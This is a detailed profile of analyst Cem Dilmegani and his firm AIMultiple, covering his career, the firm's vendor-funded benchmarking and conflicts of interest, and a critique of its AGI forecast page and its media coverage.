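# Cem Dilmegani: career, the founding of AIMultiple and work as its principal analyst

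## Who is Cem Dilmegani, and what did he do before and alongside AIMultiple?

Cem Dilmegani is a computer engineer and former management consultant who works as the principal analyst of AIMultiple, a firm that compares and tests business software and AI products. People outside business software know him mainly for a frequently updated AIMultiple web page that collects forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. His AIMultiple staff page, *Cem Dilmegani*, lists broadcast interviews on Korea24 in November 2025, about AI and job losses, and on American Variety Radio in April 2026, about artificial general intelligence.

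An industry analyst is a person or firm that studies the products in a market and publishes comparisons for buyers. A vendor is a company that sells the software or AI products an analyst writes about. AIMultiple uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks.

AIMultiple says Dilmegani has worked as a "tech consultant, tech buyer and tech entrepreneur". He was a consultant at McKinsey and Altman Solon and a technology buyer at a telecoms company, and he later led commercial growth at Hypatos, a German start-up that automates document processing. Nearly all of this comes from AIMultiple's own staff page, which gives years for his degrees but not for these jobs. The clearest outside evidence for any of the jobs is an article McKinsey published in 2014.

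### Education and consulting

According to AIMultiple, Dilmegani graduated in computer engineering from Bogazici University in Istanbul in 2007 and finished an MBA at Columbia Business School in 2012. The company says he studied machine learning at Bogazici when people commonly called it "data mining" and most neural networks had a few hidden layers. These are the layers of simple units between a network's input and output, and today's large models have dozens of them or more. He therefore learned the basic ideas early, but the field he now writes about took its present shape after he left university.

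Dilmegani advised companies on their technology decisions as a consultant at McKinsey and at Altman Solon, which specialises in telecoms, media and technology. AIMultiple says he spent "more than a decade" at the two firms combined, but does not give his titles or the dates he joined and left each firm.

In a December 2014 article, McKinsey described Dilmegani as a consultant in its Istanbul office. His co-authors, Bengi Korkmaz in Istanbul and Martin Lundqvist in Stockholm, both held the more senior title of principal. The three names are in alphabetical order, so Dilmegani's being listed first doesn't show who did most of the work.

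### The 2014 article on government digitization

*Public-sector digitization* (2014) is a four-page article that AIMultiple calls a McKinsey report. In it, Dilmegani, Korkmaz and Lundqvist argued that governments had done the easy part by putting services online, and that most of the benefit would come from changing how agencies share systems and run their own processes. More than 130 countries already offered online services, and Estonia's 1.3 million residents could use an electronic identity card to vote, pay taxes and reach more than 160 services. They estimated that capturing the full benefit could free up to $1 trillion a year in economic value worldwide, through shared services, closer integration between agencies, better control of fraud and higher productivity.

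That figure, which gave the article its subtitle, is also the article's hardest claim to assess. Dilmegani and colleagues credit it to "our analysis" without showing the calculation. They don't break the figure down by country or source of saving, or say what the change would cost to carry out. The phrase "up to" also means the figure is a maximum rather than a forecast.

They say governments struggle because different departments own different systems and data, budgets take longer to approve, and a new administration may drop its predecessor's plans. They cite a study by McKinsey and Oxford University of IT projects that also required changes to how an organisation works. In that study, public-sector projects were six times more likely than private ones to run over budget and 20 percent more likely to run late.

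The article then sets out six levers, meaning things a government can do to get further:

- commit the whole government, and each agency in depth, to specific digital targets
- coordinate IT investment centrally
- redesign processes around the person who uses them
- hire and develop the right talent
- use big data and analytics in decisions
- protect critical infrastructure and confidential data

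Britain illustrates the first lever. The Government Digital Service, a unit of the Cabinet Office, launched the gov.uk website in 2012 under a policy it called "digital by default". It recruited experienced digital leaders from several departments, gaining both their expertise and their departments' support. It then published its strategy, set scheduled targets for each department and reported often on which departments were meeting them. The government estimated that gov.uk saved £42 million within a year of its launch. In October 2013, the site had two million visits in a day for the first time.

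The article uses the Netherlands to illustrate the third lever, redesign around the user. A 2011 Dutch plan called i-NUP stipulated that officials would not ask citizens again for data that a basic government register already held. Municipalities became the first point of contact for any question, supported by a website, a contact centre and a single phone number. The rule required connected registers, so a steering group of central and local bodies agreed on technical specifications for 13 central databases and the links between them. In-person visits to Rotterdam's municipal offices fell by around half between 2010 and 2013, which Dilmegani and colleagues attribute to these changes.

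Both cases illustrate the advice but don't really test it, because the article deliberately uses success stories and describes no government that used the same levers and failed. The British case also fits the thesis awkwardly. The article advises governments to go beyond online portals, but its opening example is a portal, and the £42 million involved is a very small fraction of a trillion dollars. The Dutch case fits better because its saving depended on joining up databases that the public never sees.

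### Whether "more than a decade" of consulting fits

This claim is hard to fit with the known dates. Dilmegani graduated in 2007, and AIMultiple dates the start of its team to 2017 in its company history, so even unbroken consulting between those years would total about ten years. He also earned his MBA in that period. A full-time MBA at Columbia normally takes close to two years, though AIMultiple does not say whether his was full-time. If the telecoms job also came before 2017, he would have had even less time for consulting.

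So the claim is true only if he consulted before he graduated or kept consulting after AIMultiple began. The second seems more likely, because his Altman Solon work is undated and could fall partly or wholly after 2017, but no public source confirms either. AIMultiple was already using the same sentence in his online biography in May 2024.

### The telecoms company

AIMultiple describes Dilmegani's telecom job in one sentence, which says he "led technology strategy and procurement of a telco while reporting to the CEO". It does not give the company, the country, his title or his dates. The May 2024 and January 2026 versions of his biography are no more specific. No outside source confirms the job, and it is unclear when in his career he held it.

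If the description is accurate, the job matters to his later work because AIMultiple writes for buyers such as heads of procurement, who receive vendors' sales pitches and have to choose between them.

### Hypatos

Hypatos makes software that reads business documents, typically invoices, and enters their contents into a company's systems. Without it, someone has to find the customer's name, address, order number and invoice number, type them into the accounting software, and often correct details. Ulrich Erxleben, the company's founder, put the average cost of processing one invoice at 12 euros in *How Hypatos is capitalising on AI*, a January 2024 profile published by KfW. KfW is the German state development bank and has an indirect stake in Hypatos.

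Hypatos grew out of SMACC, a start-up that Erxleben and a friend had founded in early 2015 to automate financial documents. In mid-2018 SMACC put its AI models on its website for anyone to try, and large companies began to call. They told Erxleben that the models worked better than their own systems but needed to be connected to SAP, their accounting and business software. He founded Hypatos in Potsdam at the end of that year to make that connection. Erxleben is also a former McKinsey consultant, but KfW does not mention Dilmegani, and there is no evidence that the two men met at McKinsey.

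AIMultiple says Dilmegani led commercial growth at Hypatos, but does not call him a founder. It claims that in this period the company went from zero to a "7 digit annual recurring revenue and a 9 digit valuation" within two years. That means subscriptions worth at least one million a year, and a price of at least 100 million put on the whole company by investors. AIMultiple does not give the currency, but the euro and the dollar were close enough in value in those years that it makes little difference.

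Hypatos dates its founding to December 2018, its first product to October 2019, its seed round (the first substantial outside investment) to September 2020, and its €27 million Series A round to November 2021. DN Capital confirms that it joined at the Series A in 2021. Hypatos gives €9 million for the seed round, but UVC Partners (2020), which co-led it, announced €10 million. Global University Venturing, summarising a TechCrunch report, also gave €10 million and converted it to $11.8 million.

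None of these sources gives a valuation, but the size of each round allows a rough check. The new investors' share is the money raised divided by the company's value after the investment. At a valuation of €100 million, the €10 million seed round would have bought 10 percent of Hypatos. That is a small share for a seed round and implies a very high price for a company whose first product was less than a year old. The €27 million Series A would have bought 27 percent at the same valuation, or 20 percent at €135 million, and shares of that size are common. A nine-digit valuation is therefore quite believable for November 2021 but much less so for September 2020.

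The remaining difficulty is then the phrase "within 2 years". November 2021 is almost three years after the founding of Hypatos and 25 months after the launch of the first product, so the phrase roughly fits if the count starts at the launch. The count might also start when Dilmegani joined, but AIMultiple does not give that date.

The revenue claim is the more modest of the two, and the evidence for it is thinner. According to *A deep learning approach to document processing*, a report on the seed round in the trade magazine IDM, the company's customers at the time included Fortune 500 companies, major accounting firms and more than 300 software companies. Revenue of a million a year would not be surprising with those customers, but neither Hypatos nor its investors give a revenue figure for those years in any of these accounts.

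Dilmegani's role at Hypatos, like the valuation, is supported only by AIMultiple's own account. AIMultiple writes that TechCrunch and Business Insider covered "Cem's work in Hypatos", and it cites one article from each. Judging by their headlines, both are about the company and its 2020 fundraising, and the Business Insider article is about the pitch deck it showed to investors. The two trade reports on the same round, by Global University Venturing and IDM, do not name Dilmegani, and neither does the history that Hypatos publishes. He was also not among the seven managers on Hypatos's website in late 2025. These omissions are weak evidence against him, because reports on a funding round usually quote the chief executive, and a company has no reason to list a sales leader who left years ago.

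### Two jobs at once

Dilmegani's time at the start-up Hypatos must have overlapped with his work at AIMultiple, rather than preceding it as the staff page might suggest. The 2024 version of his biography lists him as principal analyst "since 2017", and in September 2017 he published an article in *International Banker* on the jobs that AI would put at risk in banks. Hypatos did not exist until December 2018. AIMultiple became a company and took on its first customers in 2019, the year Hypatos released its first product. How he divided his week between the two is unknown.

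The overlap has some bearing on how to read AIMultiple's early work. Hypatos sold AI software to large companies, and AIMultiple had been writing for buyers of enterprise AI and automation since 2017. For part of that time, AIMultiple's principal analyst was also responsible for selling a product in a field his firm covered. His AIMultiple biography discloses the Hypatos job but not its dates, so someone reading a 2019 or 2020 AIMultiple article on document automation cannot tell whether he was working for Hypatos when it came out.

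## How did AIMultiple begin, who pays for it, and what does Dilmegani do there?

According to its own history, AIMultiple started in 2017 as a group of people writing about business technology and became a registered company in 2019. Datreal, a website that republishes business-register data, dates AIMultiple OÜ, an Estonian private limited company, to 15 April 2019.

No register records AIMultiple's informal start, but some work published in 2017 is evidence of it. Dilmegani's article on AI in banking came out in September of that year. His *AGI/Singularity*, the company's best-known page, first appeared in mid-2017, according to a 2023 reply posted under it on the company's behalf. The two founding dates are therefore both correct, because they describe different events.

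AIMultiple stated in an older version of Dilmegani's biography that he founded the firm in 2017. In the current version, it says only that he has been its principal analyst since then. The company history mentions a "founding team", which implies that others were involved, but AIMultiple does not name anyone else. AIMultiple's *Employer Job Posting*, an undated advert that Dilmegani placed with Bogazici University's careers centre, mentions two unnamed senior colleagues: a head of research with more than three decades in emerging technology, and a chief customer officer who had led teams at consultancies such as McKinsey for over a decade. The second description would also fit Dilmegani's own biography. Neither post appears on the current staff list of 18 people.

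AIMultiple now lists its headquarters in Singapore and a regional headquarters in Estonia, but all its staff work remotely and the addresses are for deliveries. It probably registered in Singapore in the summer of 2022. Singapore company numbers begin with the year of registration, and AIMultiple's begins with 2022. Its number comes shortly before that of an unrelated company, which registered on 11 August 2022 according to Companies House's *AI AVATAR PTE. LTD*, an entry in a Singapore company directory.

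AIMultiple's name comes from its view that, while people used to value companies by financial measures such as net income, a technology company's AI capabilities will determine its worth in future. It wants to help companies use AI to "multiply their value". The name also seems to refer to the "multiple", the number by which investors multiply a year's earnings to price a company, though AIMultiple doesn't say so.

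### Ownership

AIMultiple describes itself as 100 percent employee-owned. *Research Integrity Through Independence and Transparency*, its statement of commitments to readers, adds that the company has never taken money from outside investors. Datreal lists Dilmegani as the sole owner of the Estonian company. He works there, so "employee-owned" is literally true of that company, but most people would take the phrase to mean that the staff share the ownership. They may do so through the Singapore company, whose owners AIMultiple does not name.

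The more useful part of the claim is that AIMultiple has no outside investors. It therefore cannot share investors with the vendors it tests, a problem it criticises in other firms that publish benchmarks.

### From explaining products to testing them

For its first six years, AIMultiple mostly explained technology. It began covering sales and marketing software in 2018, data collection in 2020 and cybersecurity in 2021. By the end of 2022, it had published more than a thousand articles.

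AIMultiple launched its first benchmark, a standard test that scores several products, in 2023. It covered proxies and unblockers, which companies use to collect data from websites in bulk. A proxy relays a request so that it seems to come from somewhere else, and an unblocker gets past a site's defences against automated visitors. In 2024, AIMultiple benchmarked data loss prevention software, which stops confidential files from leaving a company. AIMultiple says it launched more than 100 benchmarks in 2025, on subjects including AI coding, bias and hallucination (a model's false statements presented as fact).

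The company now says it has "about a thousand" articles in total, including those benchmarks. That is no more than it claimed for 2022, so it has either removed many older articles or counted loosely.

Dilmegani's *LLM Latency Benchmark by Use Cases*, updated in August 2026, is typical of the newer work. AIMultiple timed 11 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 20 short questions and 20 coding requests. It ran each one three times per model, for a total of 1,320 requests. It capped the length of answers so that wordy models would not look slow, and began every prompt with a unique block of text so that providers could not save time by reusing earlier work.

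On the short questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 began its answer after 0.75 seconds. Tencent's Hunyuan HY3, which reasons before answering, took 14.6 seconds. On the coding requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished in about 5.5 seconds, while the models that reason by default took 18.5 to 35 seconds.

These times depend on the host as well as the model. Opus 4.8 ran on Google's servers in Europe, where AIMultiple's test machine was. The older Opus 4.7 ran through Anthropic's service and took about two seconds to start. Dilmegani acknowledges that the shorter network path explains part of the gap. A buyer on another continent could find that the models rank differently.

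AIMultiple has shared datasets since May 2026, which makes its results easier to check. The free download for the latency test contains the summary data behind the charts. Readers must join the company's Premium service to get the more detailed results.

### How many people it reaches

The older biography gave AIMultiple's reach as one million businesses a month. By May 2024 AIMultiple had changed this to "hundreds of thousands of businesses", citing Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. As of late 2026, AIMultiple claims about 300,000 monthly visitors, whom it describes as business decision makers and technologists. It says they include people from 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue.

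The apparent steep decline may be due to the figures measuring different things. One business can send many visitors, so a count of businesses should be lower than a count of people from the same traffic. Yet the older figure, which is for businesses, is the larger one. Unless the audience shrank a great deal, at least one of the labels is wrong. Traffic estimates also cannot show whether a visitor makes software buying decisions.

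AIMultiple also says that peer-reviewed research has cited it more than 2,700 times, based on Google Scholar searches for the company and Dilmegani. Google Scholar also includes theses and unreviewed papers, so some of those citations may not come from peer-reviewed work.

### Who pays

Businesses can read AIMultiple's articles and product lists for free. The company explains how it makes money in *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis*. Part of its revenue comes from customers who have nothing to sell to its readers. AIMultiple advises businesses that use technology, supplies market data to investors and management consultants, and carries out commercial due diligence, which means checking a company's market and prospects before an investor buys into it.

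The rest of AIMultiple's revenue comes from vendors, including software companies and frontier labs (developers of the most advanced AI models), that subscribe to its benchmarking services. AIMultiple does not say what share they provide. It refuses clients that are based in any of 48 countries with low scores on a human rights index, or that earn a fifth or more of their revenue there.

The model used to be more direct. In the undated job advert, AIMultiple said that "tens of technology vendors" sponsored its articles and vendor lists. Vendors now pay for measurement, which is easier to defend, although one benefit from the world of sponsored lists has survived. A subscriber gets:

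- a place in benchmarks even if its product is too little known to qualify, which AIMultiple discloses
- a link on its product's name
- detailed results for each task in a test
- new tests after its major releases
- a quota of suggestions for new benchmarks in its field
- access to Dilmegani for advice on its product and on how to sell it
- a place at the top of any list for which AIMultiple has no performance data

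A subscriber cannot withdraw from a benchmark, influence its results or contribute to AIMultiple's research. Vendors do not review articles before publication. Afterwards, AIMultiple changes a result only to correct an error of fact or method, and anyone can ask for one to be corrected.

The only public figures for the size of the business are the Estonian company's. According to Datreal, it lost €87,500 on revenue of €148,200 in 2022 and made a profit of €33,800 on revenue of €246,300 in 2024. The 2024 revenue is less than €14,000 for each of the 18 people on the current staff list, so the Estonian accounts are unlikely to cover the whole business. Estonian revenue also halved in 2022, when the Singapore company was registered. Part of the business may have moved there, but no Singapore accounts are available to confirm it.

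### The conflict of interest

AIMultiple openly acknowledges a conflict of interest in its work. Vendors will pay for a kinder review, while buyers want an objective one, so an analyst without rules is likely to favor the vendors who pay. Its answer is to disclose every subscriber it mentions, rank products by measured performance where it can, and earn part of its income from customers other than vendors.

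This works best where AIMultiple has tested something, since a subscriber with a poor score cannot buy a higher position. The ban on withdrawing is just as important, because vendors could otherwise pull out quietly and leave only their good results visible.

It works much less well for lists without performance data, where AIMultiple puts subscribers at the top. It sorts everyone else by whatever figure best tracks market share, or alphabetically if it has no such figure. In its *Editorial policy*, the July 2024 version of its research guidelines, the company named employee numbers and customer reviews as typical examples, and admitted that vendors sometimes write the reviews themselves.

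AIMultiple tells readers about the paid positions in its lists, but a buyer in a hurry will still start at the top. The company complains that buyers with little time choose products by the vendor's marketing budget instead of capability, but it creates much the same problem by listing its own customers first.

The disclosure is also easy to miss. In tables, AIMultiple identifies a subscribing vendor by linking its product's name. Someone who hasn't read AIMultiple's funding policy will probably take this for an ordinary link, though it is one of the things the vendor pays for. A clearer notice below the table of contents lists the subscribers an article mentions, but AIMultiple promises it only to readers on desktop computers.

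Even in a real test, payment can affect what AIMultiple measures and when. If two rivals release new versions in the same month and AIMultiple retests only the one that subscribes, its table will compare one company's new product with the other's old one. AIMultiple does not say whether it retests rivals at the same time. Subscribers can also use their detailed results to see which tasks they failed and work on those before the next round. These are risks in the system's design, and there is no public evidence that payment has distorted any particular ranking.

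Ranking by performance can also exaggerate small gaps. In the latency test, Opus 4.8 was 0.05 seconds faster than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on short questions. AIMultiple promised in its 2024 guidelines to leave out differences that were unlikely to recur, but the latency article reports no check of whether this one would recur.

AIMultiple tightened a separate rule in February 2026 by removing a section on shares in private companies from its commitments. It explained that its analysts "no longer hold shares in private companies that are customers of AIMultiple", so at least one analyst had previously held a stake in a customer. The company does not say who, in which customer or for how long. Its current rules bar analysts from owning shares in vendors in the fields they cover, apart from small holdings through index funds.

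### Dilmegani's duties

Dilmegani has the final say on what AIMultiple publishes. At least three people read each article, and he finalises it. He also leads the benchmarks. AIMultiple says the other analysts and the technical team "support Cem in designing, running and evaluating" them.

That is a lot of reading for one person. Under the 2024 guidelines, AIMultiple reviews every article at least once a year, so a library of a thousand articles means reviewing about 20 a week, in addition to the new benchmarks. Some errors get through, such as a sentence in the latency article that breaks off mid-word and starts again.

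The other people who check articles have changed since 2024. The guidelines then called for a second analyst, not credited on the article, to check its sources. AIMultiple now lists the analyst who researched the topic and the researcher who runs benchmarks in that category. They bring more technical knowledge but may be less independent, because the person checking a benchmark article may also have run the benchmark.

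Dilmegani is also the company's contact for vendors. Other analysts may question vendors for their research but may not answer vendors' queries or requests. A vendor that wants a correction writes to Dilmegani, who reviews the request and may then speak to the analyst. When a reader reports an error, AIMultiple promises to resolve it within five business days.

AIMultiple bars its analysts from accepting gifts, fees or free travel from vendors in the fields they cover. It makes one exception, letting Dilmegani accept paid travel to vendors' events on the grounds that he is responsible for communicating with vendors.

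These rules keep vendors from pressuring the junior analysts who write about their products. All of that pressure falls instead on Dilmegani, who advises subscribers, hears vendors' complaints, travels at vendors' expense and approves the rankings. He also owns the Estonian company, so he gains personally when vendors subscribe. AIMultiple's published rules do not provide for anyone to review his decisions. He handles both sales and rankings, jobs that larger organisations often give to different people, though that is hard to do in a firm of 18.

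### Who wrote an article with his name on it

Other analysts usually contribute to the AIMultiple articles published under Dilmegani's name. The company's 2024 guidelines credited the analyst who researched and drafted a piece as "Researcher" and Dilmegani, who finalised it, as "Author". AIMultiple gave itself until January 2025 to apply this to every page.

The division of labour still holds in late 2026, but the credits have changed. In February 2026 the forecast page, *AGI/Singularity*, named both Dilmegani and Sıla Ermut, an industry analyst at the company, at the top. By November only Dilmegani's name was there, and Ermut was listed at the foot of the page under "Researched by". Her colleague Nazlı Şipi is credited in the same way on the latency benchmark. Neither page has the word "Author" beside Dilmegani's name any longer, and AIMultiple's suggested citation for each lists both people,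 with him first.

Journalists tend to notice only the name at the top of the page. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* said Dilmegani "conducted" an earlier edition of the forecast analysis, without mentioning anyone else.

Dilmegani has worked on that page himself. When a reader pointed out a misread source in 2021, he replied that he had tried to explain the point better in the article. In September 2026, however, Ermut answered a reader's questions about the data.

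His name on an AIMultiple article is therefore good evidence that he approved the text and is responsible for it, but weaker evidence that he wrote it or ran the test. The fairest way to cite recent articles is to list both names, as the company does. His interviews and the pieces he signed alone, such as the 2017 banking article, are better sources for his personal opinions.

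## What does Dilmegani's work say about when AGI will arrive and what it will do?

In the November 2026 version of AIMultiple's forecast page, Dilmegani and Sıla Ermut put the arrival of AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. They write that most AI experts consider AGI inevitable, and that white-collar employment will fall sharply once it exists. They base the date on other people's forecasts, which differ. Those from company leaders and prediction markets mostly fall within about a decade, while most of the surveys of researchers give dates around mid-century.

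### Counting to 10,000

The page's title refers to "10,000 Predictions Analyzed", a total made up of more than 6,000 survey respondents, 3,900 entries from prediction markets (sites where people bet on or post forecasts of future events) and 18 individuals.

The version archived in April 2024, AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024), covered about 1,700 people in five surveys. The May 2025 version, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, covered a total of 8,590: 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 answers on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 individuals. Most of the increase came from Metaculus and one very large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

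These are counts of people. AIMultiple did not examine 10,000 separate forecasts, and its graph shows a survey of thousands as a single date. Some of the counts are also too high. AIMultiple gives 550 participants for a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 170 people answered it. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,714 answered the question AIMultiple uses. But the market figure looks too low. Three Metaculus questions account for all 3,900 entries, so the figure cannot include the 1,100 people on Manifold, which AIMultiple also lists as a source.

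These mistakes barely affect the dates, but they make "10,000" a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

### How the graph combines forecasts

AIMultiple groups forecasts by whether they come from individuals, scientific surveys or prediction markets. For each year, it plots a weighted average for each category but does not state the weights. Weighting by the number of participants would be the obvious choice, and the four market forecasts from August 2026 illustrate the effect this would have.

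| Site and milestone | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first "weakly general" AI | 1,800 | 2028 |
| Metaculus: AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 180 | 2029 |
| Metaculus: first "general AI" | 1,900 | 2033 |
| Manifold: AI passes a high-quality, adversarial Turing test | 1,100 | 2034 |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. For example, averaging the last three forecasts, weighted by number of participants, gives (180 × 2029 + 1,900 × 2033 + 1,100 × 2034) ÷ 3,180, or about 2033.1. Including the first forecast, which is for a weaker kind of AI, moves the average almost two years earlier, to about 2031.3, even though none of the individual forecasts has changed.

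Users of Kalshi, the third market in the graph, put a 45 percent chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. That probability covers only one company, and AIMultiple does not explain how it converts the figure into a date.

Mixing surveys can also create trends that aren't there. In May 2026, a reader asked why scientists surveyed in 2012 had expected AGI in 2045, but those surveyed in 2018 had expected it in 2068. Ermut replied that researchers had probably realised how difficult general intelligence was. A simpler explanation is that the two surveys had different questions and participants. The largest group in the 2012–13 survey was 72 participants in an AGI conference, who might be expected to favour early dates. The 165 experts in the 2018 survey estimated when AI could do 99 percent of the tasks that people do for pay.

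Ermut's explanation has a little support. Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), included some researchers who had answered an earlier survey. The year by which their combined forecast gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

The best evidence of a real trend comes from surveys that repeat nearly the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares three such surveys. The even-odds date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The last drop followed the release of ChatGPT, so the surveys support Dilmegani and Ermut's claim that forecasts moved earlier after it.

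### The early date and the surveys

Dilmegani and Ermut's short answer puts AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s, in line with the markets and company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Dilmegani and Ermut also write that most surveys put even odds on AGI between 2047 and 2061, but they do not explain why their short answer leaves these surveys out.

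Newer expert forecasts have not closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 2047. In January 2026, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competition record, gave even odds of AGI by 2041.

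Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system to outperform 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Altman defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

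Even small changes in a question's wording affect the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, some researchers named the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events should be close together.

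Even people with similar training who use the same definition of AGI and look at the same data reach very different conclusions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

The surveys are not necessarily more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median answer was a task that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours. Experts who underestimate progress over a few months may also underestimate it over the next decade. Dilmegani and Ermut's early date could well be right, but it favors some forecasts over others rather than summarizing them all.

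### Whether experts think AGI is inevitable

Most of the surveys on the page cannot show that experts consider AGI inevitable, because they mainly asked when it would arrive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for example, 352 researchers answered questions about timing after Grace and colleagues told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Two of the surveys let experts express doubt. In a 2019 survey of 32 experts, 21 percent answered that the singularity would never occur. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that most of its panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 percent. These results make it fair to call AGI "likely", but "inevitable" is too strong.

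The 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century also makes the even-odds date later. The institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, assuming AGI does arrive this century. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the chance under that assumption has to reach 62.5 percent, since 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. That is halfway between the experts' two estimates, so the overall even-odds date is roughly 2057.

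Dilmegani and Ermut also argue that because human intelligence is fixed and machine intelligence is growing, machines must eventually overtake people unless they reach a hard limit. Progress could also slow without reaching such a limit, for example if chips, electricity or data ran short. They discuss those shortages elsewhere on the page and cite an estimate that computing power for AI can keep growing until 2030.

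### AGI and the singularity

AIMultiple uses "singularity" for a hypothetical event that would rapidly increase machine intelligence. It often treats this as equivalent to AGI, and describes its AGI graph as showing "the anticipated year of the singularity". In January 2024, a reader asked whether AIMultiple was using "singularity" to mean the achievement of AGI, but no reply appears under the question.

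The difference matters because a machine could match human abilities without quickly making itself far more intelligent. According to AIMultiple's summary of the Müller and Bostrom survey, respondents gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AGI, and a 75 percent chance within 30. Someone who reads the graph as a forecast of superintelligence could therefore be wrong by decades.

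### What the page gets right, and an old number

The forecast page is easier to check than most articles on the subject because it has about 60 references, a changelog and a free download of 274 data points. It also includes past expert predictions that were too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said in 2016 that radiologists would be unnecessary within five or ten years, but hospitals still need thousands of them.

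Some claims remain out of date despite the frequent updates. Dilmegani and Ermut write that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 can do tasks that take a person nearly an hour. Dilmegani published the same sentence in May 2025 about the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and AIMultiple has since changed the model names but not the task length.

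The measurements come from METR, which tests AI capabilities. The figure of "nearly an hour" was far too low well before AIMultiple's November update. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest tasks that AI could complete on METR's benchmark in April 2026 took a person 1.5 hours. The Anthropic model doubled that to just over three hours in May.

Both figures are for 80 percent reliability rather than the 50 percent AIMultiple uses, so the gap is even wider than it looks. They also appear in the write-up of a survey that AIMultiple cites. The mistake makes AI look less capable than it is, so correcting it would strengthen the case for AGI arriving early.

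In 2021, a reader pointed out to Dilmegani a misread source about Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. Winston had apparently been joking when he predicted human-level AI in 20 years, and had said he would give that answer only "with a knife at my throat". Five years later, Winston is still on the list with a date of 2040 and a note that he found the date hard to estimate.

### How the press reported it

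Live Science reported in 2025 that, according to the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AGI would arrive by 2040 at the latest. The survey's result was a 50 percent chance by 2047, so Live Science gave the wrong year and presented an even chance as a certainty.

The wrong year probably came from AIMultiple, which was still giving 2040 in May 2025. AIMultiple may have used only the half of the survey in which researchers had to name a year. Their average answer was 17 years from 2023, or 2040. AIMultiple had also written that human-level AI was "estimated to occur until 2040", which is easy to misread as a deadline. It has since corrected the date to 2047.

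Later coverage was even less precise. bb.lv's *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025) relayed a Focus article about a Daily Mail story and reported that scientists had named "the exact date" when technology would surpass human intelligence. It described the 8,590 forecasts as coming from scientists and entrepreneurs, but 38 percent were answers on Metaculus, which is open to the public.

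### Jobs and the economy

Dilmegani and Ermut expect white-collar employment to "plummet" once AGI exists, while people continue to do well in physical jobs. They reason that it would not be rational to pay a person to sit in front of a computer if a machine were more intelligent and efficient.

AGI's effect on employment depends on its price as well as its ability. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI even if running it costs five times as much as the equivalent human labour. At that price, many employers would still have good reason to hire people, so employment might not fall until years after AGI arrives, as the cost drops.

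AIMultiple looked for early signs in American employment data from 2019 to 2024. White-collar workers made up 45 to 48 percent of the total throughout. This measure is imprecise because it counts all sales and healthcare practitioner jobs as white-collar, including shop assistants and nurses. Desk jobs could shrink considerably before the share changed much. The data also end before the most capable AI agents appeared.

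More recent evidence from banking suggests a gradual change. Fortune (2026) reported in June that banks were likely to hire fewer graduates but unlikely to stop hiring them, partly because junior analysts later become managers. Antony Jenkins, a former chief executive of Barclays, expected banks to use AI for individual tasks over the coming years rather than to run the whole business. This evidence is consistent with some loss of entry-level work, but it cannot test a forecast about what happens after AGI.

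The title of Dilmegani's 2017 *International Banker* article warned of "millions of jobs at risk". City AM's *From mild to wild* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI could remove up to 20 percent of European banking jobs, or about 400,000. That implies Europe has around two million banking jobs, so a loss of millions would have to be spread across the world.

Dilmegani and Ermut also give reasons why AGI might change less than people expect. Even the best machine may need to run real experiments to find a cure for cancer, and intelligence alone cannot supply the patents, scale or exclusive access that make many companies valuable. They add that IQ has no correlation with wealth above about $40,000. This point is weaker, because leaving out everyone below a cut-off tends to shrink any correlation.

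### Fear of AI and the interest in early dates

Dilmegani and Ermut write that most scares about AI come from outsiders misinterpreting research, and that some people "claim to fear AI because they may profit from more regulation" or gain attention. They do not name anyone or give evidence for this accusation, which was not in the April 2024 version.

Some people may well have such motives, but concern is also common among those who build the technology. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues that AIMultiple cites for its dates, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Dilmegani and Ermut do not mention this result, although they end by calling for "careful oversight".

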